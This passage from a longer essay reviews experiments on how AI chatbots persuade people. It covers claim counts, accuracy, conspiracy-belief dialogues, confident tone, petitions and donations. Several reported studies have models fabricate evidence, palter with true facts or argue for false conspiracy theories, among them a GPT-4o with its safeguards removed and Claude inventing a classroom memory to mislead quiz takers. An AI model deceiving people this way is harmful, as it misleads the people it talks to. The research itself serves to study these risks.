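Alternatively, most claims may do nothing for a given person, and a longer list may help only because it is more likely to include one that persuades them. Suppose, as an invented example, that each claim has an independent 5% chance of changing a particular person's mind. The chance that at least one of *n* claims succeeds is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. Another 37 claims would raise it only to 98%, so returns would diminish under this explanation too.

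A chatbot with enough room can match arguments to a person without personal data. A microtargeter uses personal data to guess which argument will work and sends only that one, whereas the chatbot can send them all and let the person respond to whichever fits, without knowing which it was. This would explain why personal data added so little in long conversations, and why the clearest gains from tailoring came from very short texts. If this explanation is right, personal data should help an AI limited to 55 words more than one that can write 294. Researchers could test this, but these experiments cannot settle the matter because they did not vary personal data.

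The remaining possibility is that people respond to the number of claims without weighing them. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), Petty and Cacioppo distinguished a central route, in which people think carefully about the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which a simple cue changes their opinion. Their examples of cues include attractive or expert sources and the number of arguments. Cues matter more when people are less willing or able to think a message through.

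The Japanese page *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality of arguments from their number") summarizes a 1984 experiment in which Petty and Cacioppo tested this with a message in favour of a new graduation exam. They told some participants that the exam would start the next year and others that it would start in ten years, and varied both the number and the quality of the arguments. When the exam was ten years away, more arguments persuaded people more, regardless of quality. When it was a year away, adding strong arguments made the message more persuasive, but adding weak ones made it less persuasive.

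Few participants in the AI experiments had much personally at stake in issues such as returning historic objects from British museums, so a long list of facts could have persuaded them by its length. But they spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation, which suggests that many were thinking about the issue. Their ratings do little to distinguish these explanations, because a person impressed by a long list might also report strong arguments and a lot of learning. A clearer test would keep the number of claims at 37 but make most of them weak or irrelevant. If opinions still moved as far, people would be responding to the number of claims.

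## True evidence and apparent evidence

Counts of fact-checkable claims include false ones, so if people respond to the number of claims they hear, a chatbot may be able to misinform them as easily as it informs them.

A chatbot discussing the theory that governments spray chemicals from aircraft ("chemtrails") to control people's behaviour could cite accurate evidence against it, such as the fact that the white trails are mostly ice, which forms when water vapour from the engines freezes. It could cite inaccurate evidence for the theory, such as an invented laboratory report of sedatives in the trails. Or it could mention, truthfully, that the US military seeded clouds over Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War. This isn't evidence of mind control, but a listener who doesn't notice that may become more convinced of the theory. Researchers call misleading people with true statements *paltering*.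 All three are apparent evidence because they look like support in a short conversation.

### Accuracy in the UK experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o with web search to rate every claim in the UK conversations from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The average rating was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. The two fact-checkers who had checked the claim counts also rated accuracy, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.84. A cut-off of 50 is generous, but the results were much the same on the full scale. A bigger limitation is that GPT-4o rated claims one at a time, so a true but misleading claim would pass as accurate.

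The most persuasive models and prompts tended to be less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The table shows four other changes the researchers tested.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
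|---|---|---|
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 pp | −12.53 pp |
| Adding the reward model to open models | +2.32 pp | −2.22 pp |
| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | +0.26 pp, not significant | +4.89 pp |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information | −0.73 pp, not significant | −2.51 pp |

In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and personal data, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in an average condition. These conversations also contained about four times as many claims. People therefore heard between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of 5, so it isn't obvious that they left worse informed overall.

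### Whether falsehood itself persuades

Persuasion and inaccuracy could have risen together for two reasons. False claims may persuade better than true ones, since a model that is free to invent can always produce the ideal statistic. Or the errors may be a by-product of having to supply many facts, because a model that runs out of facts it can state reliably makes up the rest.

The instruction to fabricate tested the first explanation. Llama 3.1 405B was no more persuasive with this instruction than with the ordinary information prompt. The P-value of 0.157 implies a rough 95% interval of −1.7 to 0.3 pp for the difference, so a large benefit from lying is unlikely.

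But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra false claim every four conversations if each conversation has ten claims. Even if false claims were far more persuasive than true ones, such a small increase would have little detectable effect on persuasion.

Comparing all the conditions in the experiment better supports the by-product explanation. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive in any of the three studies. False claims therefore seem to be no more persuasive than true ones, but they are not harmless, because they could still be just as persuasive.

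### Whether listeners notice

In the experiments against expert human persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants whether their conversation partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. Participants who heard many inaccurate claims felt they had learned a lot, as did those who heard many accurate ones.

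Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with opinion change. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If people had discounted false claims, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasive effect better than the total did.

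Thirteen groups is a small sample, and a group that makes more claims usually makes more of both kinds, so the gap between 89% and 75% is only suggestive. The near-zero correlation is harder to dismiss, but it comes from people discussing policy with a stranger, and someone who knows a subject well might be better at spotting errors in it.

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford drew a more hopeful conclusion from the UK experiment and the election experiments by Lin and colleagues. Stafford argued that it is good news that models persuade with evidence and argument instead of psychological tricks, because anyone who persuades this way has to work with the facts. In Stafford's view, models that spread falsehoods will lose people's trust over time, and with it their power to persuade.

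This could happen if people find out about the errors later, from the news, from friends or from experience. They get little warning during the conversation itself. Stafford's argument is about how well the rest of society corrects mistakes, which a 15-minute experiment can't measure.

### Citations that people rarely check

Links to sources might help people tell true claims from false ones, but only if they look at the links. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) separated the appearance of a source from its relevance in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10.

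The software shortened GPT-4's answer to three sentences if necessary and showed it with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants got links to web pages that a search engine had found for the answer. Others got links from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page on an unrelated topic.

People trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one. People trusted answers with random links less than those with relevant links, but Ding and colleagues concluded that even random links made people trust an answer more than no links did. Participants hovered over a citation to see its web address for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (about 10%). When they hovered over a random link, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers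 without citations.

The same model wrote the answers in every group, so the extra trust must have come from the links. The statistics overstate how certain this effect is, because the test comparing zero, one and five citations treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten. People who checked the links trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they already doubted the answers.

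Trusting an answer to one's own question is also different from changing one's mind. In the US experiments by Chen and colleagues, explicit sources and numbers did not predict opinion change. To connect the findings on trust and opinion change, researchers could attach relevant links, random links or no links to the same persuasive message and measure opinion afterward.

### Dialogues that reduced conspiracy beliefs

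Conspiracy theories are a useful test of whether truth helps a persuader, because nearly all the good evidence is usually on one side. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo received these answers and tried to change each person's mind in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about a neutral subject, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

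Compared with the control group, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points on a 0 to 100 scale in the first study (interval 13.8 to 19.7) and by 12.3 points in the second (10.1 to 14.7). The reduction in the first study was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

About 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra programme. The model tried to talk them out of it as well, but did not detectably reduce their belief. This weakly suggests that the truth limits what a persuader can do. The evidence is weak because the group was only about two dozen people, and the interval for their change in belief runs from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise.

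These results show that accurate evidence can move people whom many psychologists had considered almost immune to it. No chatbot in these studies argued for a false theory, so the results don't show whether truth gives a persuader an advantage. Costello, Pennycook and Rand called this a key open question and warned that a model that lies might have more compelling arguments to choose from.

*Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 participants, compared eight versions of the dialogue to test which parts mattered. The conversations still reduced belief when people knew that the AI aimed to change their minds, when it kept its explanations short, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The only version that had no effect was the one that told the model to persuade without presenting any counterevidence. With about 160 people per version, the test could have missed a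 somewhat weaker effect from short explanations, but explanations clearly did not need to be long to work. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the dialogues also worked when people thought the AI was a human.

But facts alone are not enough. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, one begun within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the other within days of the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Little reliable information was available at either time. Participants who suspected a conspiracy either talked to a chatbot that argued against it, read a list of the known facts, or talked to a chatbot about an unrelated topic.

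The debunking conversations reduced belief by about 7 points in each experiment compared with the unrelated conversation. Compared with the list of facts, they reduced it by 5.6 points after the Trump shooting and 6.5 after the Kirk killing. By subtraction, the list, which couldn't be adapted to each reader's reason for suspecting a cover-up, lowered belief by only about 1 point.

After the Trump shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the share of the chatbot's sentences that used facts and logic was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. The chatbot used more of its sentences to urge caution, for example by pointing out that an unanswered question is not evidence of a plot. These conversations worked about as well as the more factual ones about Kirk. Both effects were smaller than those from 2024, but the studies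 had different participants and models, so the comparison is rough.

The averages also include people whom the evidence did not persuade. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) analysed the 2024 transcripts and report in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that resistance was central among the people most invested in a theory. One participant was "not as quick to trust official government sources", and another thought the AI took anything in writing as the truth. Accurate facts can't persuade people who reject the institution that supplies them. In the experiment itself, belief fell by 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4) among people who rated the theory as most important to them, a much smaller drop than the overall average.

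### Dialogues that increased conspiracy beliefs

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, made the comparison that the 2024 study had left open. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a chatbot assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. There was no control group, so the results are changes from before the conversation to after it. In earlier studies of this kind, control groups' beliefs had barely changed.

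The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. This model raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard GPT-4o argued either side just as readily, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant for either model, so on average the chatbots persuaded people about equally well of true and false conclusions.

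People also liked the misleading chatbot more. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the chatbot that argued against the theory, and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one. This is some evidence against Stafford's prediction, though the prediction could still hold once people learn that the chatbot has deceived them.

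In these experiments, a second chatbot told participants almost immediately afterwards that the first had misled them, and rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment began at 49% confidence that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour, reached 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, and ended at 10% after the correction. A prompt, complete correction can reverse the effect of false claims, but people outside an experiment seldom get one.

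Arguing for the truth did have two advantages. First, large changes of mind were more common when the chatbot argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of these participants moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. Second, arguments against a theory had a larger effect on what people were willing to post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory cut the share who would publish a post supporting it by 23.9 pp, whereas arguments in favour raised that share by at most 8.8 pp, depending on the model. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, although nobody in the experiment published anything.

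### When the model may use only true claims

In the third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The instruction made little difference when the model argued against a theory, and belief still fell by 11.0 points. But when the model argued in favour, it raised belief by only 4.6 points, down from 11.9 without the instruction.

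Part of this drop came from the model failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, where the model often began by laying out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but was only 64% as persuasive as without the rule, raising belief by between 7 and 8 points. Weaker arguments therefore account for a little over half of the drop, and the conversations in which the model did not promote the theory account for the remainder.

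The instruction also helps test the idea that errors are a by-product of making many claims. GPT-4o averaged 12.0 checkable claims relevant to the theory per conversation with the instruction and 12.6 without it. When it argued for a theory, the instruction reduced the share of claims that were plainly false (rated below 40 out of 100) from 22.8% to 5.9%. At this volume, at least, the model could be much more accurate without making many fewer claims. Accuracy may be harder to maintain in the UK experiment, where GPT-4o made twice as many claims with the information prompt, though they were counted differently.

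Newer models differed greatly in how they behaved without such an instruction. In the fourth experiment, all four had explicit permission to invent evidence. When arguing for a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 increased belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. The order was reversed for the share of false claims, which was 41% for Claude, 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that models persuade more when they lie more.

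GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. Belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points among the people the model was supposed to convince. The truth had a large advantage in these conversations because of how the model behaved, not because listeners could recognize falsehood.

Even so, an honest-sounding case for a false theory needs few false claims. In the first three experiments, most of what GPT-4o said in favour of conspiracy theories was accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that even in the quarter of these conversations with the highest average accuracy, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 under the truth instruction. This analysis was not planned in advance, and each group had only about 100 people. But it fits the idea of paltering. A model can leave out context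 or combine true facts so that they imply something false, and a listener who looked up each fact would find little to correct.

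## Confident tone and fluent style

If people rarely notice false claims during a conversation, they may judge messages partly by tone and style. Language models usually write fluently and confidently, so their style could explain some of the persuasion that earlier sections attributed to facts.

### Confidence, polish and ease of reading

A message can sound certain, be well written and be easy to understand, but these qualities don't always go together. The message "its totally the beagle" sounds certain and is easy to understand, but it is badly written. An insurance contract may be well written and still hard to understand.

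Confident tone means wording that signals certainty. Linguists who study it count maximizers, which mark the extreme of a scale ("completely"); boosters, which mark a high degree ("strongly"); and hedges, which express caution ("perhaps"). In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) connect confident tone to the "confidence heuristic", the tendency to see confident speakers as more knowledgeable, an idea they take from Price and Stone (2004).

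The heuristic works well if people who know more also sound more certain, but it may work badly for language models. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of simulated predictions and had them choose descriptions from a fixed list, such as "likely" or "highly uncertain". The models usually chose the same words for the same numbers, but stronger words did not reliably go with higher numbers, especially when the models described how certain a prediction was. Most of the nine models were small, but one was GPT-5.4.

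Well-formed prose might persuade because readers take it as a sign of education or effort, which Petty and Cacioppo would call a peripheral cue. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) compared replies by older models, including GPT-3.5, with human comments that had changed someone's mind on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. In 83% of cases, crowdworkers thought the AI's reply was more likely to change that person's view. But only the human comments had changed anyone's mind, so the result shows what looks persuasive to a bystander. The AI and human replies also differed in content, not just polish.

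Processing fluency is how easily someone takes in a message. People are more likely to believe a statement that appears in clear print or that they have seen before, apparently because they mistake ease for a sign of truth. Fluency depends on the reader as well as the text, so a doctor can skim a medical paragraph that a patient has to read three times.

### A quiz with paid persuaders

Liu and colleagues tested persuasion on questions that mostly had a correct answer. Of the 1,242 participants in their first experiment, 354 were persuaders and 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some questions tested general knowledge, such as whether Darwin sailed on the Beagle. Others paired a true answer with an invented one or asked for a forecast, such as whether petrol in California would be cheaper on a given day.

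The computer assigned 354 quiz takers to chat with a human persuader, 354 to chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, and 180 to answer alone. For each question, the computer also assigned the persuader either the right answer or a wrong one to argue for. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that the advice might not help.

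| Persuader argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a human | Claude's lead (95% interval) | Change in accuracy with Claude | Change in accuracy with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 pp (0.8 to 6.1) | +12.2 pp | +7.8 pp |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 pp (5.9 to 14.8) | −15.1 pp | −7.8 pp |
| Either | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 pp (4.7 to 10.6) | | |

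Many people would have picked the persuader's answer without any advice, so the last two columns compare each group with people who took the quiz alone and got 70.2% right. When arguing for wrong answers, Claude lowered accuracy about twice as much as a human did.

The prompt told Claude that lying was fine because its partner had agreed to the game. In one conversation, Claude claimed that Darwin's ship was HMS Endeavour and added, "i remember studying this in my history of science class". A human persuader with the same task said Darwin sailed on the Terrier.

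People who already know most of the answers have little room to improve and a lot of room to get worse, so these results don't show that Claude is better at lying than at telling the truth. When Liu and colleagues excluded the 12 questions that more than 90% of people got right on their own, Claude's honest advice raised accuracy by 15.3 pp and its dishonest advice lowered it by 10.9 pp. Claude's lead over humans in honest persuasion was no longer statistically significant.

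A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 but had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared the model with the humans from the first experiment on the two kinds of question that both experiments shared. People followed DeepSeek's advice 62.6% of the time and the humans' advice 59.3%, not a significant difference. When DeepSeek argued for wrong answers, its lead was significant, at 34.7% against 28.2%.

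### Why the models' lead shrank

Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about 1 point with each further question. DeepSeek's lead started at about 7 points and shrank by about 0.8 points per question. The human persuaders were as effective at the end of the quiz as at the start.

The models lost influence mainly when they argued for wrong answers. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while the model argued against it. Afterward, they followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%, and DeepSeek's 57.4% of the time, down from 67.0%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

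This supports Stafford's prediction that models will lose their power to persuade if people catch them spreading falsehoods. It also fits earlier research cited by Liu and colleagues, in which confident speakers lost credibility once their claims proved false. But the quiz made a dishonest adviser unusually easy to catch, because it had ten questions in a row and people already knew many of the answers. Someone who chats with a model once about pension policy is far less likely to notice dishonesty.

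People may also have tired of the models' style. A newer Claude model counted an average of 5.3 repetitive habits of phrasing per quiz from Claude, 5.7 from DeepSeek and 3.1 from the humans.

Knowing that the adviser was an AI is a less likely cause. Although 91% of Claude's partners recognized it as an AI, about half of the people with a human partner also believed they were talking to an AI. Those people followed the advice about as often as those who guessed correctly, and neither group became less compliant when the persuader argued for wrong answers. Each group had only about 160 people, so Liu and colleagues could have missed a modest difference.

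### What maximizers can explain

To find out why Claude was more persuasive than the humans, Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose a fertilizer makes plants taller, and a gardener suspects it does so by growing more roots. If so, fertilized plants should have more roots, and among plants that received the same treatment, those with more roots should be taller. Multiplying the strengths of these two links estimates how much of the extra height comes from the roots.

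In the quiz, Claude used about 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than the human persuaders did. Among people with the same kind of persuader, compliance with the advice was about 10.4 percentage points higher for each additional maximizer per 100 words. Multiplying these figures gives about 1.5 percentage points (interval 0.8 to 2.8), or a fifth of Claude's lead in compliance.

Claude hedged less than people did, but this didn't explain its lead, because quiz takers who read fewer hedges were no more likely to follow the advice. Boosters didn't explain the lead either, because Claude used fewer of them than people did and they didn't predict whether quiz takers followed the advice.

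Length may have mattered more than any of these markers, although maximizers had the clearest association with compliance. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the humans wrote about 14. When Liu and colleagues analysed length, emotional tone and the three markers together, length accounted for an estimated 4.8 pp of Claude's lead and maximizers for 1.4 pp. The estimate for length was not significant (interval −1.4 to 10.9), perhaps because the difference in length was so large that the analysis could hardly separate it from everything else about Claude.

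There are other reasons to doubt that maximizers caused much of the lead. Claude wrote roughly 700 words over a ten-question quiz, so 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words comes to about one extra maximizer per quiz. A single "absolutely" is unlikely to have changed many answers. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest that maximizers may be a proxy for other, unmeasured features of the text.

Their word lists are also crude. The list of maximizers has only eight words and leaves out "definitely", which Claude used repeatedly in the published example conversations. Claude's message about HMS Endeavour sounds very confident but contains no maximizer. It does contain "about", which is on the list of hedges, in the claim that Darwin wrote about beagles. Liu and colleagues caution that their counts ignore how a word is used.

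The computer assigned the persuaders at random, but not their use of maximizers. A persuader may write "absolutely" because the quiz taker has just agreed.

DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive. Maximizers were also associated with compliance in the DeepSeek analysis, so Liu and colleagues concluded that other, unmeasured features of its messages had made them less persuasive. That may be right, but it means counting maximizers is a poor way to predict which model will persuade more.

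### Harder to read and deliberately untidy

Ease of reading can't explain Claude's lead, because its messages were harder to read than the humans'. By a common formula based on word and sentence length, Claude's text had a US grade level of 8.2, DeepSeek's 7.1 and the humans' 3.5. Claude's sentences averaged 10.9 words, compared with 5.4 for the humans', and 26% of its words were difficult, compared with 18% of theirs. Liu and colleagues suggest that complexity may have helped by making the models seem more expert.

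Such formulas measure processing fluency only roughly. One human persuader, asked how confident they were, answered "very", which is simple text but doesn't help the reader understand the answer. Eighth-grade text is also easy for most adults, so ease of reading might still matter in a comparison with difficult prose.

Polished writing is also an unlikely explanation. Claude was instructed to write casually, with occasional typos and missing punctuation, so that it would resemble a person typing in a hurry. It was more persuasive than the humans despite these errors.

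### The opposite pattern in policy conversations

In their experiments on policy opinions, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues looked for the same markers and found that the AI used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the human persuaders. Adjusting for all three did not reduce the AI's advantage. If maximizers make people more persuasive, using fewer of them should have made the AI less persuasive, but it still outperformed the humans by a comfortable margin.

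The difference between the two tasks may explain these conflicting results. A quiz question has an answer that the persuader might know, so a confident tone is useful information for someone who doesn't know it. Whether Britain should keep the monarchy is partly a question of values, so a listener learns little from "absolutely" except that the speaker feels strongly.

The quiz also left little room for anything except tone, because a human persuader who writes 14 words can state an answer and sound sure of it but can't offer much evidence. The policy conversations were long enough for the AI to make dozens of factual claims. Many of the human persuaders in those conversations were also debaters, canvassers or tournament winners, who may have sounded more certain than the ordinary participants who gave advice in the quiz. Neither team varied the task, the length and the persuaders separately,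 so these explanations remain guesses.

The policy result counts against maximizers as a general explanation, but it doesn't rule out confident tone, because a chatbot can sound certain without any marker words by stating one precise figure after another. Counting words cannot separate that confidence from the information itself.

### Changing only the tone

The better test is to give people the same content in different tones, but few experiments have done this. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that it is hard to produce texts that differ only in persuasiveness.

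The effect of hedges is especially hard to attribute to tone because hedges also change what a sentence claims. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people translated expressions such as "very likely" into numerical probabilities, and on average they gave higher numbers for more confident expressions. Someone who takes an umbrella after hearing "it will almost certainly rain" but not after "it will possibly rain" may be responding to the higher probability rather than the confident tone. Likewise, Chen and colleagues found that hedging went with less opinion change, but this may be partly or wholly due to the weaker claims.

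Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, came close to an ideal test of tone. They showed 304 Americans short AI answers to factual questions and AI comments on opinions. A language model had rewritten each message in hedged, neutral and definitive versions, with instructions to keep the content the same. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message. The researchers also varied detail separately from tone. Less detailed messages gave one key fact and one source, while more detailed ones gave at least two of each, plus statistics.

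On average, beliefs moved toward the AI's position by 10.6 points after hedged messages, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after definitive ones. Compared with hedged messages, neutral ones also made people more likely to switch sides, but definitive ones did not. More detail increased both belief change and switching, whatever the tone.

Hedging made messages less persuasive, but adding "undoubtedly" to a plain statement did not seem to help. Wu and colleagues used the models' default answers, which contained no hedges, as the neutral version. A persuader who lets a model write as it normally does may therefore already have the most effective tone.

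The experiment's design limits this conclusion. Everyone saw all three tones, so a phrase such as "I can confidently say" may have seemed odder than it would in a single conversation. Some hedged versions also withdrew part of the claim, with phrases such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer". The experiment covered both facts and opinions, but the main analysis did not test whether tone mattered more for one than for the other. That test might have helped explain why the quiz and the policy conversations gave different results.

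A model's uncertainty can also appear beside its answer instead of in the wording. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested three such displays. Two lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, from 4.25 to 4.09 and 3.96 on a five-point scale.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, controlled the wording more tightly by swapping individual words, such as "might" for "definitely", while keeping the reasoning unchanged. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a description of a situation, an AI's moral verdict on it and the AI's explanation. Some explanations were sound, and others left out a step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail.

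Confident wording did not make people agree more with the verdict. Average agreement was 3.70 out of 7 with hedged explanations, 3.85 with neutral ones and 3.78 with confident ones. Trust in the system barely changed either. But the share of people who reported an error in the reasoning fell from 50.4% with hedged explanations to 47.0% with neutral ones and 40.5% with confident ones.

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. If so, it could help false claims go unnoticed even when it doesn't make them more convincing. But the percentages for the three tones seem to include people who read sound explanations, because all three are well below the average for flawed ones. People reported errors in 39% of explanations with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, an average of about 58%. Confident wording may therefore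 have made people less willing to report errors, whether or not they were real, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

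## Actions, lasting effects and reach

Most of the results so far come from survey questions that paid participants answered minutes after a conversation. Harm usually requires people to act. A fraudster needs a payment, a campaign needs votes on a particular day, and the nurse's employer needs the nurse to accept the shift. The features that change opinions in an experiment may not be the ones that get people to act.

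### Signing real petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether chatbots could change what people do. They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 British adults from Prolific. In each experiment, they assigned every participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Most participants then talked to a leading AI model that tried to get them to sign. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

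Signing the petition took some effort. Participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition, and click a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

The persuasive conversations lasted about 7 minutes on average and raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 percentage points in the second. In the first experiment, people who had talked to the persuasive AI were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with the petition's organization when they could switch it to another charity.

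AI can change some actions as well as opinions, but the size of one effect did not predict the size of the other. If the same features changed both, the conditions that most increased support for a petition should also have produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the first experiment's 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across the second experiment's eight persuasion strategies. Neither was distinguishable from zero.

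Correlations from so few points are imprecise. Rough 95% intervals, calculated from the number of combinations, run from −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.78 in the second. These results therefore don't rule out a fairly strong relationship.

The results for information are more convincing. In the first experiment, the prompt that asked for facts about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), compared with 0.07 for other prompts. It raised signing by about 12 percentage points, while the others raised it by 13. In both experiments, the more people said they learned from a combination, the more it increased their support (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85). But how much they said they learned did not predict signing (correlations of −0.15 and −0.16).

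In the second experiment, facts about the issue lost the advantage they had in changing opinions and were the weakest of the eight strategies for getting people to sign, at 16.2 pp. A prompt that described all the strategies and let the model mix them did best (23.7 pp), followed by helping people plan when and how they would sign (21.2 pp) and leading them through a series of growing commitments (20.6 pp). Chance is unlikely to explain the differences among the eight strategies (P = 0.002). Even so, the weakest strategy had about two thirds of the effect of the strongest, so a factual conversation still produced many signatures.

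A likely reason is that the two effects came from different people. Support rose mainly among those who did not already back the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Another statistic about facial recognition does little to change the view of someone who already opposes it, but that person may never have signed a petition.

These results leave the case against personalization incomplete. The 0.43 pp gain from personal data in the UK experiment was a gain in opinion, and Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues warn that comparisons between personalized and generic messages may come out differently for behaviour, though they did not test personal data themselves. Caffier and colleagues did measure money in their study of charity posts, and tailoring helped in one experiment but not in the other.

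### Facts about a cause and facts about a gift

The last experiment in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' contest between AI and human experts was on donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from the same fundraising firm as before, which had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The 2,888 participants chatted by text with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, with an AI about a non-political topic. Each participant then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

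Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. The difference between Claude and the canvassers was 14.7 percentage points of the bonus (interval 11.3 to 18.1). Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

The prompt told Claude to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. What a pound buys for a hungry child is a fact of this kind, whereas the fact that many children go hungry is about the issue. Someone who already cares about hungry children might still wonder what their donation would achieve.

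The experiment doesn't show that the right kind of information drives action, because Claude had only one prompt. It may have beaten the canvassers because it wrote more and faster, as it did in the contests over opinion. In the petition experiment, the strategy based on what a person's action achieves ranked fourth of eight at best, so its effect was between 16.2 and 20.6 pp, at most 4.4 pp larger than the effect of facts about the issue.

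The participants' ratings also suggest that Claude's advantage over the canvassers came from more than facts about impact. Its largest leads were on helping people form a concrete plan (15.0 points out of 100) and on drawing commitments from them (12.6 points). Its lead on facts about impact, which the prompt asked for, was smaller (10.3 points). The researchers point out that people who had just given money may have rated everything about their partner more highly. A better test would give the same model two prompts, one for facts about need and one for facts about impact, and hold the length of its replies constant.

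A signature and part of a £1 bonus are also small commitments, so neither experiment shows how people would respond to a request for their savings or to pressure from an employer.

### How long the effects last

In the first study of the UK experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after one month and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. Some effects have faded faster. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the effect of conversations with the model's voice version on party preference was only 0.8% a week later.

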